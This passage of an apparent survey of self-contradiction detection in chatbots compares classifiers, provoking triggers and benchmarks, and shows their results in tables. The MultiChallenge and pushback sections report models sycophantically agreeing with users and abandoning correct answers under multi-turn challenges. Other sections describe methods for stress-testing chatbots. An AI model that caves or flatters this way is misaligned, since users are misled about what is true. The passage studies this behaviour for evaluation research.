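Finally, the detector never compares one part of a response with another. Sato and colleagues quote a chatbot that says it has been to a place before, then says in the next sentence that the place is in a country it has never visited. They examined 50 contradictory responses from each of eight chatbots, and for seven of the chatbots, at least four responses contradicted themselves this way. They found no such case among the 200 contradictions they sampled from DECODE. People apparently don't make this mistake when they write contradictions on purpose, so a detector trained on DECODE has few chances to learn to recognize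 it.

Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because every additional comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If each comparison independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a response checked against 15 earlier utterances would have a 14% chance of at least one.

### Why the better test score belonged to the worse detector

The whole-history detector did better on the main test set but much worse on conversations with chatbots. The table shows the accuracy of both detectors with RoBERTa trained on DECODE. Nie and colleagues made the last two test sets by altering contradictory conversations from the main test set.

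| Test set | Share that are contradictory | Whole-history detector | Pairwise detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, written by people | Half | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| Human-bot conversations | Half | 70.03% | 84.69% |
| Main test with two unrelated turns inserted | All | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Main test with the contradicted turns removed | None | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The last row helps explain the reversal. Nie and colleagues deleted each utterance that workers had marked as evidence, along with a neighbouring one so that the speakers still took turns. In the conversation about food, this removes "Oh, disgusting" and the line that names the dish. Ben's final remark becomes a little odd, since nobody has mentioned sprouts, but it no longer contradicts anything he said.

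The whole-history detector still reported a contradiction in about 66% of these conversations, even though they no longer contained the contradicted statement. It must have been using other cues, probably in the final utterance.

The way Nie and colleagues built the dataset could easily create such cues. Every contradictory conversation ends with a line that someone wrote to create a contradiction, while the other final lines come from ordinary conversations. Lines written to contradict might contain more negations or more abrupt changes of attitude. Nie and colleagues blame "superficial patterns" but don't identify them.

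A detector that had learned to recognize deliberately written endings would produce all four results in the whole-history column. It would do well on the main test, and inserting two turns wouldn't hurt its performance, because the ending stays the same. It would do badly with chatbots, which don't write contradictions on purpose. It would also flag most of the conversations from which the evidence had been removed.

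The pairwise detector has this problem too, and flagged about 22% of those conversations. To check whether its advantage comes from ignoring the other speaker, Nie and colleagues gave the whole-history detector only the last speaker's utterances. This raised its accuracy on human-bot conversations from 70.0% to 73.2%, still far below the pairwise detector's 84.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing utterances one at a time.

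The main test is also a poor guide to which language model to use. With the pairwise method, BART beat RoBERTa on the main test, 94.5% to 93.2%, but scored only 79.2% on human-bot conversations.

The choice of training data matters more. A pairwise detector trained on Dialogue NLI scored 76.5% on the main test and 75.3% on human-bot conversations. One trained on two general, non-dialogue NLI datasets scored 77.4% and 73.2%. Training on pairs from real conversations was therefore not enough, probably because Dialogue NLI covers a narrow range of facts. Combining DECODE with four other datasets didn't improve the pairwise detector's score on human-bot conversations either (83.6%, compared with 84.7% for DECODE alone).

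### Contradictions by people and by chatbots

Even 84.7% may overstate how well such a detector works on chatbots. In 2024, Sato and colleagues trained a pairwise detector on about half of DECODE. It scored 95.2% on human-written contradictions, but between 54.0% and 65.5% on responses by eight chatbots. Half of those responses were contradictory, so guessing would have scored 50%.

Sato and colleagues gave the detector the relevant utterance along with the response, so it failed at comparing the two, not at finding the utterance. Training on an equally large set of chatbot responses raised the range to between 69.0% and 80.0%, although none of those responses came from the chatbot under test. Accuracy on human-written contradictions fell to 84.2%.

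Contradictions that people are asked to write are more obvious than those chatbots produce, which are often contradictory only on one reading. Sato and colleagues looked at responses that at least one of three workers considered contradictory. The other two workers agreed in 78.4% of the human-written cases but only 30.4% of the chatbots' cases. *CDCONV*, a Chinese benchmark from 2022, similarly criticizes DECODE because its mostly human-written contradictions differ from those that users meet.

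### What happens when contradictions are rare

The human-bot test set is balanced, but real conversations aren't. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran their best pairwise detector on every chatbot utterance in the conversations from which they had built the test set. These conversations contain 8,933 utterances, including the users', and 381 contradictions by the chatbots. The detector had a recall of 74.28% and a precision of 23.94%, from which the numbers of right and wrong flags follow:

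| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions found | 381 × 0.7428 | 283 |
| Contradictions missed | 381 − 283 | 98 |
| All flags | 283 / 0.2394 | about 1,180 |
| False alarms | 1,180 − 283 | about 900 |

Contradictions made up 4.3% of all utterances. If the chatbots produced about half of the utterances, about 8.5% of their responses were contradictions, and the detector flagged about 26% of their responses. A developer who used it to block contradictions would block all the flagged responses, and three out of four of them would be sound. Precision was about as low when Finch and colleagues tested this detector on other chatbots. Nie and colleagues also used the detector to choose among candidate replies, where a false alarm only rules out a usable candidate.

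The low base rate explains only part of this. On the balanced test, an accuracy of 84.69% with the same recall implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the sound conversations. In the full conversations, it wrongly flagged about 22% of the chatbots' sound responses. A 5% rate there would have produced only about 200 false alarms and a precision near 59%. The sound examples in the balanced test must therefore have been easier than ordinary chatbot responses, and correcting the balanced test score for the base rate alone would still have overestimated precision.

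Some of the 900 false alarms are debatable, however. The detector flagged 44% of the responses that one checker had called contradictory, 46% of those that two had, and 74.3% of those that all three had. The last figure equals the recall, so the 381 contradictions must be the responses that all three checkers called contradictory. If only one or two did, flagging the response counted as a false alarm.

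### Ranking chatbots and judging single replies

The same detector looks much better for comparing chatbots. For each type of chatbot, Nie and colleagues averaged the detector's probabilities over at least 180 utterances and compared the result with the share of contradictions that people had found. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

A detector can do this while most of its flags are wrong, because false alarms add to every chatbot's total. Let *b* be a chatbot's true rate of contradictions, *R* the detector's recall and *F* its false-alarm rate. The share of responses it flags is then

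*Rb* + *F*(1 − *b*) = *F* + (*R* − *F*)*b*

If the detector's recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F* are the same for every chatbot and *R* is larger, the share of responses it flags always rises with the chatbot's self-contradiction rate *b*. With a recall of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 22%, the detector would flag about 24% of the responses of a chatbot that contradicts itself 4% of the time, and 28% for one that does so 12% of the time. This ranks the two correctly, although 88% of the flags are wrong for the better chatbot and 69% for the worse one. Random errors average out over enough responses, making the difference visible, but averaging can't help determine whether a single response is a contradiction.

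In the published chart, the rates of self-contradiction that people found range from roughly 4% to 12%, while the detector's average probabilities range from roughly 0.15 to 0.5. A constant false-alarm rate would give a much narrower spread in the detector's averages. The chatbots that contradicted themselves more often probably also produced more responses that the detector wrongly scored as contradictory.

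That helps the ranking as long as the two tendencies occur together. They might not in a new kind of chatbot, such as one that tells stories in the voices of several characters, which could get a bad score without contradicting itself. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variation between chatbots unexplained, so the detector could easily rank two similar chatbots in the wrong order.

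### Retests with large language models

Newer work often replaces the trained classifier with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to assess another system's output. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still compares two texts, such as an earlier utterance and a new one, but uses an LLM judge to decide whether they are consistent, on the grounds that trained classifiers may miss subtle contradictions.

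The pairwise method may also be less necessary with large language models. *VISTA* (2025) tested a checker that verifies one claim at a time on Sato and colleagues' data. Adding the full conversation improved F1 for every model, by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and 61.2 for GPT-5. In 2021, by contrast, the detector with the full conversation was the one that failed on chatbots. The comparison is loose, because the 2021 detectors were trained on DECODE and could pick up its accidental cues, while a prompted model is given the task in its instructions.

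*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a recent retest of DECODE. It applied 17 kinds of small change to DECODE conversations, such as a spelling mistake, a synonym or an added negation, with about 100 examples of each. People then checked whether each change had altered the correct answer. The models saw the whole conversation and a one-line question asking whether the last utterance contradicted it.

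The score is the share of conversations in which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after the change. A model scores 0 if it is right both times or wrong both times.

| Model | Average over all changes | Negation | Speaker or object roles swapped | Casual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on DECODE | 8.8% | 29% | 14.3% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 31% | 20.6% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.1% | 30% | 7.4% | 4% |
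| Llama 3.1 | 5.1% | 30% | 11.8% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% | 25% | 16.2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.2% | 25% | 19.1% | 6% |

The large models handled casual wording better than BERT did, but negation lowered their performance about as much as it lowered BERT's. With only 100 conversations per change, the gap between 25% and 31% could be due to chance. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that the models rely on matching words between the conversation and the last utterance rather than on logic. Telling GPT-5 that someone had added a negation did not help.

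Part of the instability may come from the labels. Adding a negation changed the correct answer in 41% of the conversations, and the people who judged the altered versions agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. Otmakhova and colleagues don't report each model's accuracy on the original conversations, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 would beat the 84.7% that a pairwise detector reached in 2021.

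## Conversations designed to provoke contradictions

Collecting contradictions from ordinary conversations is slow. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, who built *CDCONV*, read 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 exchanges and contained roughly one contradiction each, so about 3% of the chatbots' replies were contradictory. At that rate, finding 4,000 examples would require reading about 120,000 replies.

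Researchers often provoke contradictions with questions that chatbots tend to answer inconsistently. This lets them read far fewer conversations to find contradictions, but the error rates they measure depend on the questions as well as on the chatbot.

### Asking about earlier statements

Asking a chatbot about something it has already said can provoke a contradiction. *Addressing Inquiries about History* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit comments. DialoGPT names "The Unforgiven from Metallica" as its favourite movie, but when the user asks what it thinks of The Unforgiven, it replies that it has never heard of it.

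Li and colleagues automated this kind of questioning. Two chatbots talk to each other for up to 15 turns, while a program scans one chatbot's messages for names, places, dates and similar details. A language model turns these details into questions, and the program asks that chatbot one of them. For example, "I would love to visit New York next year" leads to "Where would you like to visit next year?" The main conversation then continues as if nobody had asked.

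An NLI classifier or a person compares each answer with the statement the question was based on. Neither has to search the conversation, because the method already identifies the two messages that might conflict. People took about 24 seconds to check a conversation this way, compared with 59 seconds for an ordinary one.

Li and colleagues tested four chatbots. Three experts from their own lab also chatted with each one at least ten times and scored its consistency from 0 to 1.

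| Chatbot | Experts' score | Contradictory answers, according to people | Contradictory answers, according to the classifier | Questions per conversation | Contradictions per conversation, according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | 0.85 | 24% | 26% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| DialoGPT | 0.64 | 38% | 33% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| DialoFlow | 0.60 | 41% | 36% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| BlenderBot | 0.41 | 44% | 43% | 6.4 | 2.7 |

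The experts, the human labellers and the classifier all ranked the four chatbots in the same order, which is unlikely to happen by chance because there are 24 possible rankings. But the experts were told to question the chatbots again about earlier statements, so they were running much the same test by hand. Their agreement shows that a program can replace them, but not that the ranking would hold in ordinary chat.

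The classifier was much less reliable on single answers. Its F1 against the human labels was 65.5%, and its correlation with them was 0.44, even though Li and colleagues had chosen the threshold that worked best on those labels. Like Nie and colleagues' detector, the classifier could rank chatbots correctly while often misjudging single responses.

The ranking also depends on whether one counts contradictions per answer or per conversation. Plato had the lowest rate per answer, but DialoGPT had the fewest contradictions per conversation, half as many as Plato. DialoGPT seldom mentioned names or dates, so the program had little to ask it about. A chatbot can therefore look more consistent by saying less about itself.

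### Eight triggers and their success rates

Zheng and colleagues compared eight ways of provoking a contradiction. Each test conversation had four messages: an opening message written by a person, the chatbot's reply, a second user message chosen or composed by a program, and the chatbot's second reply. Human labellers removed conversations that made no sense, then looked for three kinds of contradiction in the second reply.

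The first kind is a reply that contradicts itself, such as "No, I only have a daughter" in answer to a question about having children. The second is role confusion, in which the chatbot replies as if it were the user. The third is history contradiction, in which a reply conflicts with anything earlier in the conversation. These are mostly self-contradictions, but they include cases where the chatbot forgets what the user said. In the 200 ordinary conversations, the three kinds made up 16%, 18% and 54% of the contradictions, and most of the rest were conflicts with facts or with the time of day.

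The table shows how often each trigger provoked a contradiction. The columns for any contradiction show the total of the three kinds, since each reply received only one label.

| Second user message | EVA, history contradiction | EVA, any contradiction | PLATO, history contradiction | PLATO, any contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short remark, such as "Emm" | 4% | 18% | 3% | 31% |
| A question about what the chatbot said | 31% | 42% | 17% | 30% |
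| A question about what the user said | 31% | 40% | 22% | 35% |
| The same type of question, starting with "Do you know" | 62% | 68% | 43% | 49% |
| The first question, paraphrased | 24% | 32% | 21% | 30% |
| The first question with a synonym | 25% | 33% | 18% | 25% |
| The first question with an antonym | 32% | 41% | 16% | 22% |
| The first question with a negation | 28% | 39% | 15% | 23% |

Adding "Do you know" to a question about the user's own statement roughly doubled the rate of history contradictions. In one example, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom beautifully in autumn, and the chatbot agrees. The user then asks whether it knows which season they bloom in, and it says it doesn't. "Do you know" makes "I don't know" a natural reply, which may explain much of the increase, though perhaps not all of it, because the two sets of questions weren't identical. Answering "I don't know"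 here is a milder fault than claiming to live in both Beijing and Shanghai, but both get the same label.

The choice of trigger can change which chatbot looks better. EVA contradicted itself or the conversation more often than PLATO with seven of the eight triggers, but PLATO did worse after short remarks, because it then confused the speakers' roles 27% of the time. A test with only questions about earlier statements would have largely missed this weakness.

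### Detecting the provoked contradictions

After filtering, *CDCONV* has 11,660 conversations, of which 4,351 (37%) end in a contradiction. That is about eleven times the rate in the 200 ordinary conversations. Two people labelled each conversation, and a third joined them to settle disagreements.

Zheng and colleagues used the collection to train three types of detector. The first compares the chatbot's two replies and ignores the user's messages. The second takes all four messages as a single text. The third, which they call hierarchical, runs three classifiers in sequence, one for each kind of contradiction, and stops when one finds a contradiction. Each classifier gets only the messages relevant to its task. The one for role confusion, for example, gets the last three messages, because the opening question might make it less accurate.

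The table gives the results with a Chinese version of RoBERTa. Accuracy is for deciding whether the reply is contradictory, and the other columns show F1 for each kind of contradiction.

| Detector | Accuracy | Reply contradicts itself | Role confusion | History contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's two replies only | 75.7% | 29.1% | 46.5% | 63.4% |
| All four messages together | 78.6% | 28.8% | 43.3% | 70.9% |
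| Hierarchical | 80.4% | 33.0% | 48.1% | 71.0% |

A program that always answered "no contradiction" would be right about 63% of the time. Classifiers trained only on general Chinese NLI data did little better, at about 65%.

The user's messages help detect contradictions because many of the chatbot's replies mean little without them. In one conversation, the user asks which animals the chatbot likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats", then says it dislikes cats.

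Nie and colleagues' whole-history detector, by contrast, did worse on chatbot conversations than their pairwise one, probably because it had learned to recognize DECODE's human-written endings. In *CDCONV*, chatbots wrote both the contradictory and the consistent endings. Its conversations are also very short, so they contain little irrelevant text.

A detector may still be able to use a shortcut. About 60% of the conversations with a "Do you know" question end in a contradiction, compared with 26% of those with a short remark. A detector that reads the user's second message could improve its score by learning which questions usually lead to contradictions.

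F1 is low for replies that contradict themselves, probably partly because examples are scarce. Only about one conversation in 22 has such a reply. Other errors occur when detecting a contradiction takes arithmetic or everyday knowledge. For example, the detector finds nothing wrong when one chatbot says it works two or three hours a day, then gives its hours as 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m.

### Follow-up questions and the worst of 100 replies

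Questions that make a chatbot repeat itself are somewhat unnatural, and people more often ask for further details. Sato and colleagues suspected that such follow-up questions also cause contradictions. They examined 50 of the contradictions in Nie and colleagues' human-bot conversations and found that 25 were replies to a follow-up question.

To find more such questions, they took conversations between people and calculated how strongly each question depended on an earlier statement:

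*score* = *P*(question | statement kept, later messages removed) / *P*(question | statement removed)

The probabilities come from BlenderBot. If someone says she hurt her toe doing ballet, the question "Do you do ballet practice often?" is fairly likely even without the messages in between, but unlikely if nobody has mentioned ballet, so it gets a high score. Several chatbots that answered this question in her place said they had never done ballet.

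In a preliminary test, Sato and colleagues compared the highest-scoring questions with randomly chosen ones. Ten people judged each reply. At least two of them saw a contradiction in 16.7% of the replies to high-scoring questions and 9.4% of the replies to random ones. When at least four had to agree, the figures were 4.7% and 1.4%. Follow-up questions provoke contradictions, but how much they seem to help depends on how many judges have to agree.

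For the full collection, Sato and colleagues added a second kind of selection. Each of eight models generated 100 candidate replies to a question, and Nie and colleagues' detector picked the one it rated most likely to be contradictory. Three people then judged that reply. It counted as contradictory if at least two of them found it contradictory, and as sound only if all three found it sound, which excluded about a fifth of the replies. This left 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 sound responses.

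About 30% of the replies were contradictory under this procedure, but that figure reflects the worst of 100 attempts rather than a typical reply. Among the replies that Sato and colleagues kept, 58% of BlenderBot 2's were contradictory, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's.

### Whether errors made by models are better training data

Detectors trained on this collection recognize chatbots' contradictions better than those trained on DECODE. They also did better when seven chatbots replied to questions that Sato and colleagues had drawn at random from two other collections of conversations. Accuracy on those replies ranged from 64% to 82% after training on this collection's model-made examples, and from 52% to 68% after training on DECODE's human-written ones.

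But this comparison is unfair to DECODE, because a detector trained on DECODE had picked every reply in these test sets for looking contradictory. The replies without contradictions are therefore likely to include many that mislead such detectors. A detector trained on other data wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes.

Nie and colleagues' human-bot conversations are a fairer test because nobody selected them this way. With equal amounts of training data, a detector trained on the model-made examples was still more accurate (78.7%) than one trained on DECODE (74.9%). But a detector trained on all of DECODE, about twice as much data, reached 82.9%. Sato and colleagues suggest this is because both DECODE and the human-bot test contain many conversations between speakers who have just met.

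So for the same amount of data, model-made examples seem to be better, but their advantage is probably smaller than the main results suggest. Part of the advantage comes from ambiguous cases. Of the contradictions that only the detector trained on model-made examples caught, 51% had the support of just two of the three labellers, compared with 43% of those that both detectors caught.

### Self-coherence tests for newer models

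Newer tests instead provoke contradictions by giving the model a reason to abandon what it said. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 273 conversations that test four skills. Fifty of them test self-coherence, the ability to stay consistent with earlier responses. Each conversation has a fixed history, and the model writes only the last response.

In one of these conversations, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and tells the user to register it after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later says the e-reader is connected and asks whether all that's left is to choose a book. Most of the models agreed and left out the registration. The contradiction comes from agreeing with the user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, rather than from inventing a new life story.

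Language models drafted these conversations to make other models fail, and people then edited them. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it. This selection would limit the six models' average score to at most 50% if they responded the same way again. On self-coherence, the six models scored between 14% (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 45% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

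Scores have risen a lot since the original paper, in which the best overall score was 41.4%. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.7% over all four skills, according to *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol leads the current ranking by Scale Labs, the research group that maintains the test, with 82.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7%. The current scores are not exactly comparable with those in the original paper, because Scale Labs has since revised 54 of the tests and changed the model that grades them.

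It is also unclear how much of this progress is in self-coherence, because the newer scores are averages over all four skills. Gupta and Siegel found that self-coherence remained "stubbornly difficult" while models improved at remembering instructions and information about the user.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) is a version with recorded speech. Of its 452 conversations, 83 test self-coherence, according to Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* page (the paper's table swaps this number with another skill's). Gosai and colleagues left out contrived attempts to trick the model and allowed it to revise its statements in light of new evidence. A response fails only if it drops an earlier statement without justification.

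Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on these self-coherence tests with 54%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 41%, although Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score. Chance could explain this gap because there were only 83 tests, but it is another reason not to treat overall scores as measures of consistency. The best overall score has risen only from 54.7% to 60.4%, achieved by Gemini 3.8 Flash in Scale Labs' current ranking.

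### Pushing back on correct answers

Other experiments openly pressure the model to change its answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine models multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects. Whenever a model's first answer was correct, they responded with eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

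The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer at least once. The shares follow from the paper's counts.

| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 621 | 30 | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 | 20% |
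| DeepSeek R1 | 643 | 260 | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52% |

Claude 4.5 had the most correct first answers but gave up the largest share of them, which shows that knowing an answer and keeping it when challenged are different abilities. The shares given up would be lower with fewer challenges. Averaged over the eight rounds, Claude 4.5 was still right 86% of the time. The most common pattern in every model was to give wrong answers for at least two rounds and then return to the correct one.

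Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall. Li, Krishnan and Padman suspect that such a claim makes models sceptical, but they didn't test this.

### When a changed answer is a self-contradiction

If a model answers B and then, after a challenge, answers C as though it had never said B, it has contradicted itself by any definition. The e-reader example is of this kind because the assistant agrees that only one step is left but doesn't withdraw its advice to register.

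If a model answers B and later says "I was wrong, the answer is C", it has openly withdrawn B. This is a revision if the user gave a good reason or B was wrong. It is harder to classify a model that apologizes and switches to C only because someone asked, "Are you sure?" Under the strictest definitions, this would not be a self-contradiction, because the model no longer asserts B. Gosai and colleagues would still count it as a failure, because nothing justified the change.

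It makes sense to record such cases separately, as unjustified changes of answer. A detector that looks only for incompatible statements would flag both these and sensible corrections. To tell them apart, it has to assess whether the user's objection was sound, and often it also needs the right answer. The pushback experiment avoids this problem by using questions with known answers and challenging the model only when it answers correctly. It therefore measures how well models keep to correct answers when challenged, but it would not penalize a model for defending its mistakes.

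### From provoked rates to ordinary ones

Li and colleagues also had people chat naturally with the four chatbots in their experiment. These conversations averaged 0.5 contradictions in about 15 turns, or about 3% of replies if each turn contains one reply. People found contradictions in 37% of the answers to the inserted questions.

The two figures are compatible. Let *p* be the share of a chatbot's replies that answer a provoking question, *q* the rate of contradictions in those replies, and *s* the rate in all others. The overall rate is then

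*r* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*s*

Suppose *q* is 37% and *s* is 1%. If 5% of replies answer a provoking question, the overall rate *p* is 2.8%. If 30% do, *p* is 11.8%, even though the chatbot is the same. An experiment with provoking questions estimates *q*, but *p* depends on what users talk about. A user who tests a chatbot's memory will see far more contradictions than one who asks for a recipe.

For some tests, even *q* has no clear meaning outside the test. Sato and colleagues picked the most suspicious of 100 replies, and Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations that several models had failed. A model that fails 18% of the tests in *MultiChallenge* could contradict itself in far fewer than 18% of ordinary conversations. The score can show that one model handles these situations better than another, but estimating the ordinary rate requires a sample of conversations not chosen for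 their errors.

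## Tracking claims across a long conversation

Pairwise detectors miss contradictions that depend on a combination of earlier utterances. Some detectors instead keep a record of what the speakers have claimed and check each new response against it. If a chatbot says it has never owned a pet, the detector might record that claim so that it can look it up fifty messages later.

A detector that tracks claims across a long conversation has to extract claims from each message, decide which ones to store, and compare new claims with stored ones. A mistake in extraction or storage can hide a contradiction before the comparison starts.

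### Splitting responses into claims

The checker in *VISTA* uses a large language model for all of this work. It is designed for chatbots that answer from a retrieved document, so it looks for conflicts with that document as well as with earlier claims.

The model first splits a response into the smallest separate claims, replaces pronouns with names, and lists anything the response takes for granted. In one example, a chatbot says it didn't know that Robert Downey Jr. was in *Iron Man*. This yields three claims: *Iron Man* is a movie, Downey was in it, and the chatbot didn't know he was in it.

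The model then checks each claim against the document and the stored claims, and counts it as verified if they support it. It sorts the remaining claims into contradictions, claims that lack evidence, opinions or personal experiences, and admissions of not knowing. The record keeps only opinions, personal experiences and verified claims.

This storage rule makes sense for checking facts, but it can hide self-contradictions. Suppose a chatbot says the Cleveland Guardians are the only baseball team in Ohio, and the document doesn't mention other teams. The claim lacks evidence, so the checker doesn't store it. If the chatbot later says Ohio has two teams, nothing in the record conflicts with the new claim.

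*VISTA* tested the checker on 500 conversations from Sato and colleagues' collection, half of them contradictory. The table shows F1 when the model was given only the stored claims, only the conversation, or both. In all three versions, the model split the response into claims. The last column shows F1 for an LLM judge that assessed the whole response at once.

| Model | Stored claims only | Conversation only | Both | LLM judge |
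|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 85.1% | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 76.2% | 82.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 60.6% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek | 34.6% | 50.0% | 72.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama-8B | 1.6% | 19.1% | 42.7% | 67.0% |

Given only the stored claims, Llama-8B, a small open model, found 2 of the 250 contradictions, and GPT-5 found 38. Adding the conversation raised GPT-5's F1 by 61.2 points, partly because claims lose information when they are taken out of the conversation. For example, if one claim is that the assistant's brother is in the city and another is that a brother is out of town, both could be true of different brothers, but the conversation may show that there is only one.

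The checker's instructions may be another reason. They mention checking for conflicts with earlier claims, but they define a contradicted claim as one that the document contradicts, and these conversations have no document. A model that applied the definition literally would miss most of the contradictions.

Stored claims still help when the model can read the whole conversation, but the benefit seems to be mainly for weaker models. Removing the claims lowered F1 by 23.6 points for Llama-8B and 22.7 for DeepSeek, but by only 1.0 for GPT-5.

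With both sources of information, the checker beat the LLM judge for three of the five models. (The number is four in the paper's text but three in its table.) Llama-8B scored 67.0% as a judge, barely more than the 66.7% it would have scored by flagging all 500 responses, because it called nearly every response contradictory.

Half of the test's responses are also contradictory, which makes precision look higher than it would be if contradictions were rarer. Given both the claims and the conversation, GPT-5 found 216 of the 250 contradictions and wrongly flagged 36 of the 250 sound responses. At the same rates, if 5% of responses were contradictory, only about 24% of its flags would be right. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because a detector picked Sato and colleagues' sound responses for looking contradictory.

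But precision was also low on less selective data. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from chatbot responses and found that only 8 contradicted the document or an earlier claim. GPT-5 labelled 28 claims as contradictions, and 6 of those labels were right, a precision of 21%.

### Storing claims as a graph

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses a language model only to extract claims, then compares them using fixed rules. The model turns each message into triples of subject, relation and object, much like those in Dialogue NLI. It also labels each triple, for example by whether the relation allows only one value, like a birthplace, or several, like a hobby.

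The triples form a graph whose points are subjects and objects and whose links are relations. Each link is labeled with the number of the turn it came from. A program merges subjects with nearly the same meaning so that a change of wording doesn't hide a conflict.

After each response, the program compares the new links with older links that share a point with them. It measures how similar the relations and the objects are in meaning, then tries a series of rules. The main ones, in order, are:

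| Rule | Example | Confidence in a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Only one relation contains a negation | Reading fiction; not reading fiction | 0.95 |
| The relations are opposites | Increasing soil moisture; decreasing it | 0.88 |
| The numbers differ | Owning three dogs; owning one dog | 0.92 |
| A relation that allows one value has two | Two different birthplaces | Higher the more the values differ |
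| The relations are similar, but the objects only loosely so | Blue as favourite colour; green as favourite colour | At least 0.45 |

The first rule that applies sets the confidence *c*, and the response's logic score is 1 − *c* for its worst conflict. A logic score below 0.60 caps the response's overall quality at 0.40, a failing score.

In one example, a chatbot says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and, three turns later, that it has no effect on metabolic rate. Only the second claim contains a negation, so *c* is 0.95 and the logic score is 0.05. The response is relevant and would otherwise pass with a score of 0.615, but the cap lowers it to 0.40. The program also outputs the two conflicting triples and the rule that applied, so a person can check the result.

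The last rule wrongly penalizes a response in the same conversation. In between, the chatbot says that carbohydrates are a preferred fuel source, which contradicts nothing, but the rule gives this a confidence of 0.45 and thus a logic score of 0.55. Shil and Samui call this a mild penalty and let the response pass, although their cap should make it fail. The rule's confidence is never below 0.45, so under the cap every response it applies to should fail.

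The program also ignores points such as "I" and "you". It can still compare two claims about reading fiction because they share the point "fiction books". But if a chatbot said it had never owned a pet and later recalled its old dog, the program would probably miss the contradiction unless the model had replaced "I" with a name.

The links don't record who made each claim, either, so the graph can't separate self-contradiction from partner contradiction. *CIG* (2026), which tracks claims in group discussions, avoids this problem by comparing a new claim only with earlier claims by the same speaker. When two people disagree, neither claim overwrites the other.

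Shil and Samui compared their method with a GPT-4o judge that could read the whole conversation. MT-Bench conversations have two user messages each, while those in MultiChallenge are longer.

| Measure | SKG-Eval | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of responses, MT-Bench | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Correlation with human ratings of responses, *MultiChallenge* | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with human ratings of conversations, MT-Bench | 0.73 | 0.66 |
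| Correlation with human ratings of conversations, *MultiChallenge* | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Average F1 on SKG-Probe, a diagnostic test | 79.8% | 60.4% |

The correlations are for overall quality, which includes relevance, so they don't measure contradiction detection directly. But the rules do contribute to them, since the correlation for *MultiChallenge* conversations fell from 0.74 to 0.65 when Shil and Samui replaced the rules with an NLI classifier.

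SKG-Probe tests contradictions directly, but it has only six sessions, each written to test one of the program's own mechanisms. A high score on it shows that the rules catch the kinds of errors they were written for. The comparison also uses an old judge, GPT-4o, which GPT-5 beat by 14.6 points on Sato and colleagues' data when both worked as plain judges.

The graph's clearest advantage is cost. Scoring 1,000 turns cost $0.71, compared with $27.10 for the GPT-4o judge. Most of the graph's mistakes came from extraction, such as incomplete triples or failures to link two names for the same thing.

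### Checking bookings against a database

Records are easier to keep in task-oriented dialogue, where a chatbot helps with a specific job such as booking a hotel. The important claims concern a few known properties, such as area and price, and a database contains the correct values.

*Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces an early benchmark for this setting, built from 3,190 conversations. Each has three labels showing whether its last response conflicts with the database, the earlier conversation or the user's current request. A program created the database conflicts by swapping values, and people rewrote responses to create the other two kinds.

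A reply can conflict with the user's request without being a partner contradiction, for example if it gives directions to a market when the user asked for a petrol station.

The best classifier got all three labels right for 51.3% of responses, compared with 93.2% for human experts. Always answering "no conflict" would score about 35%. The classifier was weakest on conflicts with the earlier conversation, with an F1 of 51.0%, compared with 76.1% for database conflicts. It missed one case in which the assistant said a medical centre was 2 miles away and later said it was 3 miles away. The classifier took the conversation and database as one long text, but a record with a field for distance would make this error easy to find.

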